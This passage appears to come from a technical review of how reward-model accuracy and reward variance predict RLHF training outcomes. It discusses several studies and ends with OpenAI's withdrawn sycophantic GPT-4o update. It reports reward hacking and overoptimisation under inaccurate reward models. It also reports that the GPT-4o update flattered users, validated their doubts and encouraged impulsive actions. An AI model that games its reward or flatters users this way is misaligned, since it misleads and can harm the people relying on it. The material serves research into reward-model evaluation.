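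Distribution shift doesn't fully explain the failures, which Malik and colleagues attribute to reward models that are "off policy". Three of the reward models were trained on the same comparisons, with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data. The two built on Tulu led to PPO scores of 59.5 and 60.3. The one built on Llama scored more than nine points higher on the benchmark but led to a PPO score of 56.4. All three had the same training distribution and starting policy, so the density ratios at the start were the same. The reward models must have differed in how they scored answers outside their training data, or in how far apart they scored the policy's answers. Malik and colleagues report neither the reward error nor the spread of scores on the trained policies' answers.

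Distribution shift better explains the difference between the two reward models trained on different prompts. Adding comparisons from the policy's own prompt mix raised the PPO score from 58.5 to 60.4 with otherwise equal settings. The added comparisons also included answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT itself and made the training set larger, so the prompts may not be the cause. Runs with the same listed settings differed by up to 1.3 points, so a gain of 1.9 is rather weak evidence.

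### Other correlational studies

In an earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained nine versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on preferences generated by a different reward model. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for blind comparisons of chatbots, cast 12,190 votes on the trained models. The best measures in the study's benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, correlated at 0.77 with the final rankings. Scores on the original RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, correlated negatively with those rankings.

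With only nine reward models, the estimate is imprecise: the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues had also compared many measures and categories to find the best ones. They trained with DPO on a fixed set of answers from the original model, so the reward models never scored the later policy's answers, and the experiment couldn't reveal errors on those answers. They acknowledge that PPO might place different demands on a reward model.

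They also found that a reward model's score in its weaker categories predicted the outcome better than its average score did. They suggest that a policy can exploit any weak area during training. That explanation seems to fit PPO better than their own setup, where the policy could not search for high scores. A weak category may instead have produced bad training pairs.

Later studies report weaker correlations. *R-Align* (2026) examines reward models that write out a judgement before choosing an answer. The correlation between their accuracy and the quality of the trained policies was only 0.37 on the HelpSteer3 benchmark, 0.38 on RewardBench 2 and 0.22 on the human-preference part of Frick and colleagues' benchmark. On HelpSteer3, the accuracies all lay between about 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range tends to lower a correlation. A score that also reflects the reasons given for each choice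 had a correlation of 0.95, though the comparison included the reward models that *R-Align* proposes, which may partly explain that figure. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also claims a higher correlation than other benchmarks, for both best-of-n and PPO, when the test concerns individual users' preferences.

In the widest comparison, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train four language models with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination. A gold reward model stood in for the true reward. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in gold return stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.56 to differ from zero at the usual 5% level, so none of these results shows that accuracy helped. Shang and colleagues mostly measured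 accuracy on the training prompts, so a mismatch of prompts is unlikely to explain the weak correlations.

### Reward variance

Another explanation, from Razin and colleagues, is that an accurate reward model can give the policy too little to learn from. If the reward model scores the policy's likely answers almost equally, training barely changes their probabilities. They measure the spread of these scores with the reward variance, which is the variance of r̂ over the current policy's answers to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled answers.

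Their main theorem says that the time needed to raise the average of any reward, true or learned, by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

A variance 1,000 times smaller therefore makes this lower limit ten times larger. The proof uses the fact that a language model turns internal scores, called logits, into probabilities. When the reward variance is small, both the gradient with respect to the model's parameters and the higher derivatives are small, so the gradient can't grow quickly during training.

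The A/B/C example shows how this differs from on-policy error. Suppose the current policy picks A 60% of the time, B 40% and C almost never. All three rewards below rank the actions correctly and run from 0 to 0.6.

| Learned rewards of A, B, C | On-policy error | Reward variance | Initial speed of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.6, 0 (the true rewards) | 0 | 0.0024 | 1 |
| 0.599, 0.6, 0 | 0.06 | 0.00000024 | 0.01 |
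| 0.2, 0.6, 0 | 0.18 | 0.0384 | 4 |

The last column shows how fast the policy shifts from A to B under ordinary gradient ascent on the logits, compared with training on the true rewards. The policy shifts fastest under the reward with the largest on-policy error. Although on-policy error and reward variance are both averages under the policy's own distribution, on-policy error indicates how far to trust the learned return, while reward variance indicates how quickly training can raise it.

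The best choice of reward model depends on the policy because the reward variance does. A reward model might give 1 to one excellent answer and 0 to everything else. The variance is then 0.09 for a policy that already writes this answer 10% of the time, but about one in a billion for a policy that writes it once in a billion attempts, so the second policy hardly starts to learn. Razin and colleagues prove that two reward models can each be far better than the other for some starting policies, which means no single ranking of reward models can be right for both groups of policies.

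### What the experiment separates

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models for a small language model, Pythia-2.8B. They varied the share of prompts whose training comparisons used the policy's own answers, and used answers from an existing dataset for the rest. A gold reward model labeled all the comparisons. They made a sixth reward by shrinking the differences between the gold scores without changing the ranking.

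| | 100% own answers | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% | Shrunken gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.630 | 0.616 | 0.555 | 0.438 | 0.314 | 0.111 |
| Accuracy on the policy's answers | 66.0% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 61.6% | 58.7% | 100% |
| Accuracy on the dataset's answers | 63.0% | 73.2% | 75.8% | 75.4% | 76.2% | 100% |

After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold return correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. A simple average of variance and overall accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only six rewards, one of which Razin and colleagues had designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance.

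Among the five trained reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers have a correlation of 0.999, so these models can't show which of the two matters. The choice of test distribution does matter, because accuracy on the dataset's answers ranks the models in almost the opposite order from accuracy on the policy's answers. A developer choosing by accuracy on the dataset's answers would have picked the reward model trained on none of the policy's answers. Razin and colleagues report that reward models that were accurate only on the dataset's answers worked poorly for training policies and tended to cause reward hacking.

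The best evidence that variance itself matters comes from the shrunken gold reward. Training on it raised the gold return more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes, even the unaltered gold reward did worse than a learned one. With longer training, the gold return under learned rewards levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, as expected from overoptimisation.

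High variance alone isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the best reward model differed between language models. One had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in learned return, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gains in gold return. Low variance might also explain why Malik and colleagues' mismatched reward models did well in best-of-n but badly in PPO, though confirming this would require measuring their variance.

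### Which errors affect training

Shang and colleagues ask which individual errors slow training down. In their simplest setting, where the policy can adjust each answer's logit separately, the logit of answer y rises at the rate

π(y) · [ r̂(y) − J(π, r̂) ]

An answer's logit rises fastest when the answer is both likely and has an above-average learned reward. In the original A/B/C example, with C overrated at 1 and a policy that starts from the training proportions, C is 0.46 above the average learned reward and B only 0.06. But the policy picks B about 400 times as often, so B's logit rises about 50 times as fast. The error on C is therefore harmless at first, although C eventually dominates the policy if training continues long enough. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on sufficiently rare answers have little effect over a fixed training time. The probability required for this falls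 exponentially with training time.

Some errors even help the policy improve. If a mediocre answer is much more common than an excellent one, the policy can settle on the mediocre answer and take a very long time to leave it. A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre answer low avoids this delay.

The same effect can occur with rewards calculated by a program, which developers use for maths, code and instructions with checkable requirements. Shang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on prompts with two requirements and counted an answer as correct only if it met both. When the model initially met one requirement much more often than the other, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only fully correct answers could teach it both. Half credit worked better in some other cases, so initial difficulty is not the only factor.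 Distribution shift does not contribute to this failure, because the half-correct answers that receive too much credit are common from the start.

### Testing on the policy's own answers

Shang and colleagues use their theory to modify the usual accuracy test. They sample answers from the policy and calculate the average learned reward for each prompt. If a reward model ranks a worse answer above a better one, the mistake doesn't count as long as all the worse answers score below that average, because training is unlikely to make them more common. The test needs no new preference labels, and the extra computation is small compared with a training run. The modified test usually predicted the gain in gold return better than ordinary accuracy did, and led to better choices of reward model, but its correlations were also below 0.4.

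Shang and colleagues also tried weighting each comparison by the policy's probability of producing its answers, which is closer to measuring error under the policy's own distribution. This didn't consistently help, but they had first taken a geometric average of each answer's probability over its tokens. An answer of 200 tokens that is e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as another of the same length therefore gets only e^0.5, or about 1.6, times the weight. As with the flattened weights of Ackermann and colleagues, the weighted test stays close to the original distribution, so its weak results are only slight evidence against measuring error under the policy's distribution.

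For agents that act over many steps, one can collect and label complete runs, as *RLAnything* (2026) does to test reward models on computer-use tasks. A policy model attempts each task 16 times. A program checks whether each attempt succeeded, and a stronger language model judges each step eight times, with the majority vote setting the step's label. For attempts of ten steps, this requires 1,280 evaluations per task. The stronger model replaces a gold reward model and carries the same risk of shared mistakes.

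Razin et al. and Shang et al. sampled answers from the policy before training. This is convenient for choosing a reward model, but it doesn't measure the reward model's error on answers from the trained policy.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the update had, among other changes, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and notes that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

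Biased labels are enough to explain this. Suppose a frank answer scores 1 on the primary signal and 0.4 in user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 1. In a weighted average, the flattering answer scores higher once the ratings have more than about 45% of the weight. The combined reward is then wrong even about answers that users have already rated.

Distribution shift may have made things worse. Users had presumably rated answers from earlier, less sycophantic models, and a reward fitted to their mild preference for agreement could have overrated the much stronger flattery that training produced. OpenAI's account doesn't establish this, because it doesn't compare the reward's error on the older answers with its error on the updated model's answers. That comparison would require independent ratings of both sets.

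Before the release, OpenAI tried the updated model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good too. The trial used the new model's own answers, so it sampled from the right distribution, but users' approval is a poor substitute for the true reward when the fault is excessive agreement. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific deployment test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the positive results.
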